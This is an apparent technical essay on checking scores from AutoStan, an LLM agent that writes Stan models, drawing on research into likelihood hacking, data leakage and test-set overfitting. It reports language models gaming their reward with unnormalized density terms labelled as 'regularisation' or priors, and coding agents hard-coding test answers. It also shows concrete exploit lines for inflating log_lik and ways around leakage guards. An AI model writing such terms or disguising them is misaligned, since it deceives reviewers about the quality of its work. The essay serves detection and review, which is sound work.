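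### When the readable program disappears

A C++ sampler is much harder to read than a Stan program. In Zou and colleagues' worked example, a regression that takes about seven lines of formulas becomes a 33-kilobyte C++ file. The user reviews the formulas, a diagram of the dependencies and a summary table, and relies on the tests to check that the code matches them.

*Alchemize*, the project that gives Bob's post its title, takes a similar approach. Thomas Wiecki, a core developer of PyMC, and colleagues at PyMC Labs use a language model to translate a PyMC program into a lower-level language such as Rust. The model revises its translation until the log densities and gradients match those of the original. This is a strong test because both programs should return the same numbers at the same parameter values, with no sampling noise. A reviewer can read the original PyMC program and rely on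 the test to check the Rust.

The next step Bob describes would remove PyMC and simply tell the language model about the statistical model. There would then be no original to compare with and no short program to read. Bob calls the version with PyMC "much more controllable and testable".

Commenters doubted even that version. One pointed out that matching on some inputs can't verify a translation in general. For instance, the regression program's density near the curve hardly depends on the outlier component, so tests at points near the curve could miss an error in that component. Another, a software engineer enthusiastic about language models, thought it odd to rely on a non-deterministic agent for every new model, and suggested having the agent write one general translator from PyMC to Rust, which people could test once and reuse. Wiecki had chosen to translate each model separately because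 it was quicker to develop.

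## Checking that the reported score is valid

An evaluator can do its job honestly and still report a worthless score if the model supplies the numbers that go into it. In AutoStan, those numbers come from the `log_lik` lines, which the agent writes. Suppose the agent changed the scoring line of the courier program to this:

```
log_lik[n] = normal_lpdf(minutes_test[n] | pace * km_test[n], 2) + 5;
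```

The program would compile, the sampler would run with the same clean diagnostics, and the NLPD would fall from 1.88 to −3.12, but the forecasts would be identical. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) name and precisely define this kind of failure in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*.

### When the density doesn't integrate to 1

A forecast has a total probability of 1 to spread over everything that could happen. Fix the program's inputs, such as the trip distances, and let $Z(y)$ be the likelihood that the program reports for data $y$ after averaging over its unknowns. The program exhibits likelihood hacking if, for some choice of inputs,

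$$\int Z(y)\,dy \neq 1.$$

For discrete data, such as coin flips, the integral becomes a sum. The extra 5 in the courier program multiplies every density by $e^5$, so the total is about 148 instead of 1. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so honest mistakes count too. A total below 1 also counts, even though it may well make the score worse.

Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the definition with three small regression programs. One adds two identical densities without weights. Weights of 0.5 would give back the original density, since $0.5\,p(y) + 0.5\,p(y) = p(y)$, but the unweighted sum is $2\,p(y)$, which adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats to the log density of each observation. By comparison, AutoStan's largest genuine gain, at iteration 1 of the regression run, was 0.84.

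In Stan, the proper version is `log_mix(0.5, a, b)`. The faulty version, `log_sum_exp(a, b)`, leaves out the weights, which is an easy mistake to make in a mixture model. Dropping the weights from the scoring lines of the agent's final regression model would have raised the score of every test point by at least 0.06 nats. No edit the agent kept after iteration 1 gained more than 0.031 nats.

Another of the programs counts the same data point twice, which squares its density. Whether this improves the score depends on the units. If the courier program adds each test trip's log density twice, the NLPD gets worse by 1.80, because densities per minute are well below 1 and squaring makes them smaller. With the times in hours, the densities are 60 times larger, and the same mistake improves the NLPD by 2.30.

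The remaining program adds $\log(1 + e^{-10(|\beta| - 5)})$ to the score, where $\beta$ is the slope. This term does not depend on the data, and it adds 40 nats when the slope is 1.

Two other mistakes are at least as likely from an agent that means no harm. The first is dropping a constant from the density. MCMC needs the density only up to a constant factor, so hand-written code often omits the $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ from the normal density. This is harmless in the model block, but it adds 0.92 nats per observation to `log_lik`. Stan itself drops such constants by default in some settings, and Karwowski and colleagues had to switch this off when they scored Stan programs. The second mistake can occur when a program models the logarithm of the response. The density of log minutes differs from the density of minutes by a factor of the time, so the scoring line has to subtract `log(minutes_test[n])`.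 Omitting this term improves the score on the two test trips by 2.56.

| Mistake in the courier program's scoring line | Total probability | Change in NLPD |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical components without weights | 2 | 0.69 better |
| Hand-written density without $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ | 2.5 | 0.92 better |
| Density of log minutes used for minutes | 12.5 | 2.56 better |
| Each trip counted twice, in minutes | 0.14 | 1.80 worse |
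| Each trip counted twice, in hours | 8.5 | 2.30 better |

### What a model trained on the score learns to write

To see whether such programs occur in practice, Karwowski and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model to write PyMC programs. They used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a higher reward. Each prompt included the results of three coin flips, and the reward was the log likelihood that the program reported for those flips. They requested 800 programs at each training step.

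Three flips have eight possible outcomes, so anyone can check a program by adding up the probabilities it assigns them. A valid model with a uniform prior on the coin's bias gives probability 1/4 to each of the two unanimous outcomes and 1/12 to each of the six mixed ones, for a total of 1. Because a probability can't exceed 1, a valid program can't earn a reward above 0.

The two training runs lasted 29 and 28 steps. Every five steps, the researchers computed the total for a sample of 5 to 10 programs and flagged any whose total differed from 1 by more than about 5%. By step 5, they had flagged one program out of eight in each run. They capped rewards at +20 nats to keep training stable, and the highest rewards were between +7 and +20 nats.

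Every program with a reward above +3 used `pm.Potential`, a PyMC function that adds an arbitrary term to the log density. Some of these terms had names that sounded legitimate. For example, the model labelled one term "regularisation", and it added $-10\log(|p - 0.5| + 10^{-6})$ to the score, where $p$ is the probability of heads.

This term isn't a normalized prior. It adds 46 nats at $p = 0.51$ and 138 at exactly 0.5. A reader who checks the regularisation label against the code will still find that it fits, because regularisation normally means pulling estimates toward plausible values, and the term does pull $p$ toward one half. In a regression version of the experiment, the model added a term and described it in a comment as a prior "to improve identifiability".

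The exploits stayed rare. In one run, 64 of 17,522 valid programs earned a positive reward, and in the other, 42 of 17,042 did. `pm.Potential` appeared in 4.6% and 3.6% of valid programs, respectively. For comparison, Karwowski and colleagues sampled 1,400 programs from seven untrained language models, and an automatic classifier flagged 11 (0.79%).

This comparison is inexact because the model they trained wasn't one of the seven, and its instructions listed `pm.Potential` among the permitted functions. Their catalogue of exploits also includes a program from step 0 with a reward of +7.62. The model could probably produce such programs by accident before training, and training then rewarded them.

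That matters for AutoStan even though it does no training, because it keeps any program that scores better, so an inflated score needs to occur only once to be kept. At a rate of 0.79% per program, about one in nine searches of 15 programs would contain a flawed one. The figure for AutoStan is probably lower, since the largest of the seven models produced no exploits in 200 attempts, and not every exploit raises the score.

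Karwowski and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Stan regressions. One program contained the line `target += sum(residual.^2)`, which raises the likelihood as the predictions get worse, and earned a reward of 1,841.57, compared with an average of −2.86. But training did not make such programs common, and most of the output settled on a small set of correct ones. One of the prompts included an example that scores `y` twice, so the model did not discover every exploit on its own.

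### A language that rules the exploits out

Karwowski and colleagues then designed a small probabilistic language that makes these programs impossible to write. A program must use each data point exactly once as an observation from some distribution, and only then may it reuse the value freely. It can't add arbitrary terms to the score or add densities without weights.

They prove that every program in this language has a total of exactly 1. The proof builds the program up from its parts:

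1. A part that only draws unknown parameters from proper distributions involves no data, and its total is 1.
2. A part that observes one data point contributes the density of a proper distribution, which integrates to 1 over the values the point could have taken.
3. If two parts run one after the other, they observe different data points. Integrate over the later part's data first. The result is 1 whatever the earlier part produced, which leaves only the earlier part's integral, and that is also 1.
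4. If the program branches on an unknown, its total is a weighted average of the totals of the branches. Each of those is 1, and the weights add up to 1.

For programs like these, the guarantee behind the log score applies, so a better expected score really does mean a better forecast.

This result assumes that the data have a density, and rounded data don't. The courier's times are whole minutes. A program could place a narrow spike at each whole minute, with a standard deviation of 0.01, without changing the probability of each minute. The total probability would still be 1, but the density at every recorded time would rise by a factor of about 40, adding 3.7 nats to the score for each one. Each halving of the spikes' width would add another 0.69 nats, without limit. A person reading the program would see at once that the spikes are absurd, even though the theorem doesn't rule them out.

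Real languages are harder to restrict. SafePyMC, the researchers' checker for PyMC, inspects the compiled model and rejects it if it contains `pm.Potential`, a custom density, or observations that don't come from the supplied data. It rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted one honest program. One honest program is too few to estimate how often the checker raises false alarms. The 20 exploits were selected from those with the highest rewards, and nearly all of them relied on the same function. Because Python lets a program alter its own objects while running, no such checker can catch every exploit.

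Stan's stricter syntax allows stronger checks. SafeStan forbids `target +=` and requires each observed variable to appear exactly once on the left of a `~` statement. The researchers used a lightweight version of it during 12 steps of training, after translating the PyMC programs into Stan. This version penalized 8 of 4,800 programs, five of which only mentioned `pm.Potential` in a comment.

The researchers also tried a language model, GPT-5.2, as a judge in a separate run. It labelled 9,198 programs as honest and five as likelihood hacking, and three of those five verdicts met the confidence level for a penalty. The researchers don't report how many exploits it missed among the programs it passed, but they checked samples of programs by summing over all eight outcomes. In six runs without a checker or judge, 11 of 961 sampled programs failed, while none of 638 failed in three runs with one.

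*Likelihood hacking in probabilistic program synthesis*, the conference version of the paper with the same title, concludes in its abstract that SafeStan suppresses the behaviour under optimization pressure. The sampled failure rates fit that conclusion, but there were so few penalties that it's hard to tell how much they contributed to the suppression.

SafeStan also rejects legitimate models. Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 public Stan models and had a language model try to translate each one. Of these, 62% needed no changes or only mechanical ones, which the researchers confirmed by running both versions and comparing the results. The most common obstacle was a flat prior, which isn't a proper distribution. The next most common easily fixable obstacle was a mixture, which Stan users usually write by hand with `target +=`. The researchers estimate that adding proper priors and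 a built-in mixture function would raise the share to 79.5%.

AutoStan's best regression model is one of these hand-written mixtures, so SafeStan would reject it as it stands.

### AutoStan's scoring lines

AutoStan's interface has a different weak point from the one in these experiments. Karwowski and colleagues rewarded the likelihood of the whole model, so a stray term anywhere in it could raise the score. AutoStan's script computes the score only from `log_lik`, so a stray `target +=` in the model block distorts the posterior but doesn't add to the score directly. The weak point is `log_lik` itself, because Stan doesn't require this vector to have any connection with the model. SafeStan's rules apply to the model's own density, so they would protect AutoStan only if the script took its score from that density.

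Because the program receives the test responses as ordinary data, one extra line in the model block, such as `response_test ~ normal(...)`, would train it on the test set. A scoring line could also use each response to predict itself:

```
log_lik[n] = normal_lpdf(response_test[n] | response_test[n], 0.001);
```

This gives an NLPD of −5.99 on any dataset.

The file permissions don't fully hide the test data either. If the agent wrote `log_lik[n] = response_test[n]`, the script would print the negated mean of the test responses, and other formulas would reveal other facts about them. Each evaluation can reveal at least one such number.

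On a Unix system, Python has to read a script to run it, and the script has to read the data, but the permissions Dürr describes would block both reads. Some further arrangement, perhaps a second user account, must allow them, and a reviewer should find out what it is.

A reviewer of an AutoStan program should therefore check these lines:

- Every line that contains `response_test`. It belongs in the data block and in the `log_lik` calculation, and nowhere else.
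- The `log_lik` lines, along with any functions they call. Each entry should be one complete log density, preferably from Stan's library, with nothing added or capped. Mixture weights must sum to 1, and a transformed response needs its correction term.
- The loop around them, which should run over all `N_test` points and match each response with its own predictor.
- The transformed data block, if there is one, because an agent may rescale variables there using test values.
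- The model block, where each training response should count once and every `target +=` should add a proper log density. Counting the data twice here makes the posterior too narrow.
- The evaluation script, which should average the densities over the draws before taking the logarithm, and use the same test points for every model.

For the regression program this takes a few minutes. Its mixture weights, `p_out` and 1 − `p_out`, sum to 1, and the program passes.

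Two quick runs can back up a reading of the code. Because the test responses are an input, the reviewer can replace them with a fine grid of invented values, all with the same predictor value. For the courier, the grid could be times from −50 to 75 minutes in steps of 0.1, all for a 3 km trip. For each posterior draw, the densities multiplied by 0.1 should add up to about 1. This check catches every mistake in the table above, though for log minutes the grid must include only positive times.

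For the other run, the reviewer changes a single test response and keeps the random seed. Only that response's entry in `log_lik` should change. If the parameter draws change too, the fit is using test data. In sequence models, other `log_lik` entries may also change, since one observation may legitimately help to predict the next.

Dürr reports no case of an agent abusing `log_lik`, and the scores partly support this. In the five runs on simulated data, the best model never beat the oracle score by more than 0.003, so a hidden bonus of 0.69 is unlikely. The football run has no oracle score for comparison.

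Dürr also corrected the same problem in TabPFN, a pretrained black-box predictor that the paper uses for comparison. TabPFN's built-in density function returns unnormalized values, so Dürr computed proper densities from its cumulative probabilities instead.

A different interface would make most of these checks unnecessary. Dürr mentions that another proper scoring rule, the CRPS (continuous ranked probability score), could replace the NLPD. A script can estimate the CRPS from simulated outcomes, so the Stan program would need only the test predictors, not the test responses, and would return draws of the response. Any collection of draws defines a valid probability distribution. However, the CRPS is less sensitive than the NLPD to how much probability a model gives to rare, extreme outcomes.

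### Leakage in data preparation

AutoStan's agent receives data already split into training and test sets. Many other agents write the whole pipeline, including the code that cleans the data, fills in missing values and rescales the columns. In those pipelines, information from the test set can reach the model before fitting starts.

In *SEMPIPES*, Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter (2026) report often seeing this in pipelines written by agents. The code joins the training and test data into one table and preprocesses them together, for example by filling missing values with an average over both. This is common in code from Kaggle, a data science competition site where the aim is to do well on one fixed test set. The researchers suspect that language models learned it there.

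They looked for public examples from AIDE and CatDB, two systems that generate pipelines, and list three leaking programs from each. They call this search superficial, so it shows that the problem exists but not how often it occurs. A proper count would be difficult because most benchmarks of such agents don't publish the code the agents wrote.

Software can find some of these leaks by analysing the code without running it. In *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang and colleagues (2022) built a detector for three kinds of leak: training on test data, preprocessing training and test data together, and evaluating repeatedly on the same test data. They tested it on a hand-labelled sample of notebooks (documents that combine code and its results), and 40 of the 41 leaks it reported were real. But it missed about a third of the 59 leaks in the sample, so a clean report is much weaker evidence than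 a warning.

Yang and colleagues' detector flagged 29.6% of the public notebooks in a large GitHub collection, and they found leaks in code by both beginners and experts. For leaks in preprocessing, an average of 293 lines separated the step that mixed the data from the place where the training data were used, which helps explain why people miss them. The regression program in Stan is about 50 lines long, and a text search finds every use of the test responses. However, the detector analyses Python, so it wouldn't follow those responses into a Stan file.

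*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong et al., 2025) turned this analysis into a code editor extension that also offers repairs. For joint preprocessing, it moves the split ahead of the preprocessing. For repeated testing, it inserts a call to a function that loads new test data, but the user has to supply that data.

Some leaks inflate a score much more than others. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) cites a companion study that ran clean and leaking versions of the same workflow on 2,047 datasets. The study measured the effect on AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Rescaling the data before the split, the standard textbook example of a leak, changed the AUC by less than 0.005, so it was close to harmless, at least for classifiers on tables of this kind. Choosing among models by their test scores inflated the AUC by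 0.040. A reviewer with limited time should look first for test outcomes that influence the choice of features or models.

Roth's own proposal is a library for Python and R that blocks invalid workflows, like the safe language of Karwowski and colleagues. It has eight basic operations. `split` divides the data and records a fingerprint of each part. `fit` accepts only parts with a fingerprint, and rejects the test set. `evaluate` scores a model on validation data as often as the user likes. `assess` scores a model on the test data once, and any later call on the same test set fails with an error, even for a different model.

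Roth lists several ways around these guards. Restarting the session clears the record of which test sets have been used. Splitting the same data again with a new random seed produces new fingerprints, so `assess` works again. The setting `guards="off"` disables the checks altogether, though it leaves a line that a reviewer can search for. The library also can't detect a column that already contains the answer under another name. Roth has not tested whether people who use the library produce fewer leaks, and calls this the paper's most important open question.

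AutoStan's loop would fail in Roth's library at iteration 1, because scoring the baseline would already have used up the test set. To run the search there, Dürr would have to label those data as validation data and hold back another set for the final test.

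## Telling a real improvement from adaptation to the test set

A program can do what it appears to do and have a valid score, but that score may still be partly luck. The agent may have written answers to particular test cases into the program, which leaves evidence in the code. Or it may have tried many reasonable models and kept one that happened to suit the test set, and the code would not show this. Dürr's claim that a reviewer can "always" recognize test-set adaptation is true only if the reviewer can recognize both.

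### Memorised answers

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, gave two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a task from an app that checks people's memorisation of the Quran. Each agent had to write a program that takes a noisy speech-recognition transcript, works out which verses the person recited, divides the words among those verses, and rejects anything that isn't recitation. The score is the sum of the error rates for these jobs, so lower is better. An empty program scores 2.0. Each agent did three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour, and kept a change if it improved the score.

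In the first study, the agents developed and scored their programs on the same 258 recordings. Claude's runs ended at 0.0875, 0.0852 and 0.0621, and Codex's at 0.0061, 0.0101 and 0.0050, so on the scores alone, Codex was about ten times better.

Reading the code changed that verdict. Codex's final programs contained 39, 19 and 41 verse identifiers as literal constants, and Claude's contained none. Each identifier is a six-digit string, so a short script can count them. One Codex program mapped a single garbled transcript directly to its verse. After 13 experiments, about when Claude's runs stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead, at 0.026 to 0.044. It gained the rest of its lead later, largely through hard-coded special cases like these.

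A table of the 14 letter-name prefixes that open certain chapters is also hard-coded, but it is legitimate because the prefixes are a fixed part of the text. Another Codex program merged the words of two verses whenever certain words were missing from the transcript. This rule fits one recording, although it looks general.

For the second study, the researchers set aside 107 recordings, told the agents about them, removed the expected answers from the failure reports, and isolated the runs from each other. After these changes, none of the six programs contained memorised identifiers.

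| Run in the second study | Training score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.0441 | 0.0796 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.0982 | 0.1534 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.0661 | 0.1306 |
| Codex 1 | 0.0075 | 0.0869 |
| Codex 2 | 0.0451 | 0.5882 |
| Codex 3 | 0.0082 | 0.0793 |

All six programs did worse on the held-out recordings. Codex's second run lost 0.5 by failing to reject one recording, because only two of the held-out recordings weren't recitation. In its other two runs, the held-out error was about ten times what the training score indicated, and the code contained no memorised answers that could have warned a reader. The held-out recordings don't seem to have been harder, because another agent, Cursor, did better on them than on the training recordings in all three of its runs.

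This over-tuning did little harm to the programs. Excluding rejection errors, Codex's programs had an average error of 0.085 on the held-out recordings, compared with 0.121 for Claude's. Codex's programs were better, but they were much less accurate than their training scores implied.

AutoStan's agent has much less to memorise, because it sees one average score per model and no list of failures. Apart from the `log_lik` tricks described earlier, it can adapt to the test set only through its choice of models.

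### Structure that isn't in the true process

Dürr's larger grouped dataset has 20 groups with 40 training observations each, plus 200 test points in total. The group means come from a standard normal distribution, and the observations in every group have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent's baseline already had this form. It then kept a non-centred rewrite and three changes to the model:

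- Giving each group its own noise variance improved the score from 1.4035 to 1.4025.
- Replacing the normal likelihood with a Student-t improved it to 1.4018.
- Tightening the priors after looking at the data improved it to 1.4014.

At iteration 7, the agent put the normal likelihood back as a check. The score worsened to 1.4034, and Dürr describes this as a principled ablation that confirmed the Student-t was beneficial. Removing one component to see whether it matters is standard practice, but this ablation used the same 200 test points on which the Student-t had first scored better. If those points include a few more extreme values than usual, a heavy-tailed model will score better in both comparisons.

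A reviewer would have little reason to object to any of this. Real groups often differ in how much they vary, and a Student-t distribution protects against outliers. It is also close to a normal distribution when its degrees of freedom are high, so the final model may predict almost as well as the true one. But someone reading the model could wrongly conclude that some groups are more variable than others.

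Dürr's paper shows how easy this mistake is to make. On a smaller dataset from the same process, the agent tried both the group variances and the Student-t. Both made the score worse, and Dürr's table labels the group variances "overfit". Although Dürr knew the true process in both cases, the paper's discussion lists "group-specific variances, learned frequencies" as additional structure that the agent finds when it has more data. Only the learned frequency was a real discovery, since the regression data follow a sine wave whose frequency the agent had at first fixed at the wrong value. Each edit improved the NLPD by 0.0010 on 200 test points.

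The larger run is one of the two in which Dürr suspected mild overfitting, because its best score beat the oracle's 1.4039. But the baseline, at 1.4036, had already beaten the oracle before the search began. A fitted model should normally do worse than the oracle because it has to estimate the 20 group means. Here the expected gap is about 2.5 nats over the test set, give or take a little over 2 nats for chance. The baseline instead came out 0.06 nats ahead, so this test set was already favorable to the fitted model. The search extended that lead by another 0.44 nats.

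The varying-slopes dataset shows the opposite pattern. Each of its 15 groups follows its own straight line, with the same normal noise, and there are 300 training points and 75 test points. The agent started with one line for all the groups and scored 1.8178. Separate intercepts and slopes improved the score to 1.3091, and adding a correlation between them, which Dürr says is present in the data, improved it to 1.3073. The model then had the right structure. Over the whole test set, it was 3.3 nats worse than the oracle, close to the 3.5 nats expected from estimating 15 lines from 20 points each.

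The agent then added a Student-t likelihood, a separate noise level for each group and a curve for each group. It later replaced the curves with lines that bend at $x = 0$. The true process has none of these features, but the score improved to 1.2738, within 0.8 nats of the oracle. So the search used the wrong structure to close about three quarters of a gap that came from estimating the right model. This run never beat the oracle, although it probably adapted to its test set more than the run that did.

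Dürr calls the bend "a modeling artifact rewarded by the test set". Without knowing the true process, an analyst might well have reported that the predictor's effect changes at zero.

### Converting gains to nats

Because NLPD is an average, the table also shows each gain as a total over the test points.

| Edit the agent kept | In the true process? | Gain in NLPD | Test points | Total gain in nats |
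|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intercepts and slopes | Yes | 0.509 | 75 | 38 |
| Correlated intercepts and slopes | Yes | 0.0018 | 75 | 0.14 |
| Learned frequency (regression) | Yes | 0.0010 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Group-specific variances (larger grouped data) | No | 0.0010 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Student-t (larger grouped data) | No | 0.0007 | 200 | 0.14 |
| A curve for each group | No | 0.0145 | 75 | 1.1 |
| Lines that bend at zero | No | 0.010 | 75 | 0.8 |

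A gain of 38 nats is clearly a real improvement. Among the smaller gains, size doesn't indicate which edits are real, and the two largest both came from false structure. The difference in the ablation that "confirmed" the Student-t was $0.0020 \times 200 = 0.4$ nats, so the test data were about 1.5 times as likely under the Student-t model as under the normal one.

*Cross-validation FAQ* (Vehtari, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for such comparisons. A total difference below 4 nats is small, and the models predict about equally well. A larger difference should be compared with its standard error. In the two runs just described, only the separate intercepts and slopes make a difference of more than 4 nats.

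The rule would also reject real discoveries. In the regression run, adding the sine wave gained 2.4 nats, and the two edits that let the noise vary with $x$ gained 2.2 and 2.0. The true process has both features. A reviewer who applied the rule to each edit separately would have rejected all three, although together they gained 6.5 nats.

### The standard error of a difference

Two models scored on the same test set find many of the same points hard to predict. A useful standard error therefore starts from the difference at each point. Let $d_i$ be the log density that one model gives test point $i$ minus the log density that the other gives it, and let $\bar d$ be the average of these differences. The total difference is the sum of the $d_i$, and Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, give the usual estimate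 of its standard error as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2}.$$

For the courier, the fitted model beat the overconfident forecast by 2.75 nats on the 14-minute trip and lost by 1.06 nats on the 12-minute trip. Its total advantage is 1.7 nats with a standard error of 3.8, so two trips are far too few to choose between the forecasts.

On 200 points with normal noise, a single model's total log score varies by about 10 nats from one test set to another, but most of that variation is common to both models and cancels in a paired comparison. If the agent's Student-t had 30 degrees of freedom and a well-fitted scale, it would lose to the normal model by about 0.2 nats on average on truly normal data, with a standard error of about 0.6. It would therefore gain at least 0.4 nats, the gain seen in the ablation, on roughly one test set in six.

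AutoStan's script prints only the average, so neither the agent nor a reader of its output sees a standard error. The reviewer can calculate one by rerunning both programs and saving their `log_lik` values.

Real improvements usually stand out. In a case study also titled *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, Vehtari and Bockting (2025) compare models of people's reaction times during a week of restricted sleep. They use leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from a fit to all the others. Giving each person a separate slope gained 45 nats, with a standard error of 8.6. Replacing the normal likelihood with a Student-t gained 41, with a standard error of 13, because the data contain outliers. The same change of likelihood can be an identical line of code in AutoStan's program, but it gained 0.14 on AutoStan's larger grouped dataset because the data are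 different.

Sivula and colleagues find that the standard error is often too small when the models make similar predictions, when the data contain outliers that the models don't account for, or when there are few observations. They study cross-validation, which uses the same observations for both fitting and testing. A separate test set avoids that overlap, but a small one can still give a misleading estimate.

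When two models make almost the same predictions, a tiny difference between them can look certain. In the forum thread *New loo package CRAN release v.2.10.0*, a user of loo, an R package for comparing Bayesian models, had two models with practically identical predictions. The package reported a difference of 0.1 nats, a standard error that rounded to zero, and a probability of 1.00 that one model was worse. It also warned that the difference was below 4 nats. One model may be better by 0.1 nats, but that is too small a difference to be a reason to prefer it.

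Some of AutoStan's gains are so small that the sampler's randomness matters too. Vehtari and Bockting (2026) point out in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* that any score computed from a finite number of posterior draws changes when the analyst repeats the run with a new seed. When all the predictions use the same draws, their errors tend to go in the same direction, so treating them as independent understates the total error. By a rough calculation, this noise is 0.05 nats for the difference between two models on the larger grouped dataset. The non-centred rewrite gained 0.02 nats, which is less than the noise, and the tighter priors gained 0.08, which is less than twice the noise. Dürr reduced this noise for the large regression dataset by using 30,000 draws per chain instead of the usual 1,000. A reviewer can check for it by running the same program twice with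 different seeds.

### The best of many equally good models

A standard error describes one comparison that the analyst chose in advance. A search makes many comparisons and reports the winner, whose score is likely to include some good luck. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, estimate how much. Suppose $K$ models are equally good and their measured scores differ only by independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best score will then exceed the true value by about

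$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{K - 0.5}{K}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. This is $0.67\sigma$ for two models, $1.64\sigma$ for ten and $1.96\sigma$ for twenty. The formula errs slightly on the high side, which McLatchie and Vehtari chose for safety. They tested it on simulated regressions in which none of the candidate predictors had any effect, and the average winning score over 100 datasets followed it closely.

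The bias can grow faster when each choice builds on the last, as in AutoStan. Suppose every edit is worthless and moves the total score up or down by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The agent keeps the half that happen to help, and each of these adds $0.8\sigma$ on average. Trying ten edits would therefore inflate the score by about $4\sigma$, compared with $1.64\sigma$ for picking the best of ten models once.

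AutoStan's stopping rule gives limited protection against this. If each worthless edit has an even chance of improving the score, a search that stops after three failures in a row will try 14 edits on average. AutoStan's six runs tried between 3 and 14. In practice, needless complexity usually makes the score worse, so the odds are a little below even and the searches would be shorter. Still, a long run is poor evidence that the search was finding real improvements. Dürr concludes that the agent "knows when to stop". That may be right about the models with 15 or 282 divergences that it rejected, but a model that samples smoothly can also be needlessly complex.

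McLatchie and Vehtari distinguish an inflated score from a bad choice of model. In their simulations, the selected model's score became more optimistic as the number of candidates grew, but the model still predicted new data almost as well as the best candidate. That fits the Quran study, where over-tuning gave Codex misleading scores but did little damage to its programs. It probably fits AutoStan too. Vehtari notes that extra components seldom hurt a Bayesian model's predictions if its priors are sensible and the computation is accurate. A few spurious components are therefore tolerable in a model used only for prediction, but not in one used to learn how the groups behave.

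They also turn the formula into a check, which estimates $\sigma$ from the better-scoring half of the models and tests whether the winner's lead is more than luck would explain. According to its documentation, *loo_compare.Rd*, the loo package runs this check automatically when someone compares more than 11 models, with the median model as the baseline. If the lead could be luck, the package recommends averaging the models or using a more elaborate selection method.

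This calculation gives a threshold of about 1.3 nats for the 14 scores from the varying-slopes run. The model with the bend beats the median by 1.5 nats, so it would narrowly pass, although the bend isn't real. The check assumes that the models' scores are independent, but in a stepwise search each model is a small variation on the one before. The simpler 4-nat rule would have caught this case.

### Looking at the parameters

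When a model is readable, the reviewer can also find and examine the parameters of each added component as evidence of whether an improvement is real. McLatchie and Vehtari point out that in simple nested models, the posterior of the extra parameter can be better evidence of this than the predictive score.

In one example from Vehtari and Bockting's case study, the models predict the energy content of milk in 17 primate species. A model with both brain composition and body mass beats the simpler models by only 3 to 4 nats, which they regard as no practical difference. Yet the 95% intervals for both coefficients exclude zero (1.1 to 3.7 for brain composition and −0.12 to −0.04 for log body mass). Noise in the individual outcomes makes predictions uncertain even when the data contain clear information about the coefficients.

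For AutoStan's larger grouped dataset, the reviewer would check the parameter that controls how much noise levels differ between groups. If its posterior is concentrated near zero, the groups are about equally noisy, and high degrees of freedom would mean the Student-t is nearly normal. In the regression model, the frequency's posterior should be close to 1.2 and clearly separate from the agent's earlier fixed value of about 1.05. This could distinguish the two edits that each gained 0.2 nats.

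The code shows which parameter to inspect, but the answer comes from the fit. This check is less reliable when the agent chose the model's structure after looking at the training data. If the agent noticed an accidental bend in that data and added a term for it, the same bend would make the term's posterior look convincing.

### Home advantage in the Bundesliga

The football model has to be judged without a known data-generating process. The agent's last successful edit, which gave each team a separate home advantage, improved the score by 0.0028. If the score is an average over the 99 test matches, the gain totals 0.28 nats. But a score of about 1.54 is more typical of one team's goal count than of a whole match, so Dürr may have averaged over 198 goal counts. The gain would then be 0.55 nats, still far below 4. The edit beats the median of the run's 13 scores by 0.0033, slightly less than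 the threshold of about 0.0035 that McLatchie and Vehtari's check gives for those scores.

The fitted model's differences in home advantage between teams could easily be luck. Dürr reports that Dortmund, Freiburg and Bayern benefit most from playing at home, with estimates of 0.39, 0.33 and 0.32, while Heidenheim and St. Pauli have no home advantage. On the model's logarithmic scale, 0.39 means nearly 50% more goals at home. But each team played only 11 or 12 home matches in the training data. If a team scores 18 goals in those matches, chance alone makes its log scoring rate uncertain by about 0.24, and uncertainty about its strength away from home adds to that.

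Suppose teams in one league differ in how much they gain from playing at home. In another league, all teams gain equally, but a few results happen to favour the more complicated model. The agent could write the same Stan program for both. A reviewer who reads only the program has the same evidence each time, so any rule for accepting or rejecting the edit must give the same answer for both leagues and be wrong for one. Similarly, in AutoStan's simulated data, a Student-t likelihood was a sensible response to outliers in the regression data but superfluous in the grouped data.

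In defence of Dürr's claim, reviewers bring subject knowledge to the code, and some edits are more plausible than others. A readable model makes it much easier to use that knowledge. For example, general home advantage is well established, so a model without any would be hard to defend. *During and after COVID-19* (2024) analyses 2,446 Bundesliga matches from 2016/17 to 2023/24. Home teams won 45.5% of them and away teams 30.2%, and home teams scored 0.38 more goals on average.

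Differences in home advantage between teams are more doubtful. In *Fitness, chance, and myths*, Heuer and Rubner (2008) found no statistically relevant team-specific effect beyond the general one in Bundesliga results, mostly from 1987/88 onwards. That counts against the agent's edit, though their data are old and they could have missed a small effect. *Modelling home advantage for individual teams in UEFA Champions League football* does estimate a separate effect for each team, using ten years of matches.

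A reviewer can combine this background with the test score. Suppose one reviewer reads Heuer and Rubner and gives team-specific home advantage a 20% chance of being real and useful. A gain of 0.28 to 0.55 nats would raise that to only 25–30%, even if the agent had planned this single comparison in advance. Another reviewer who starts at 80% would end at 84–87%. They would still disagree after seeing the same code and score, and allowing for the other 12 models in the run would move both estimates back toward their starting values.

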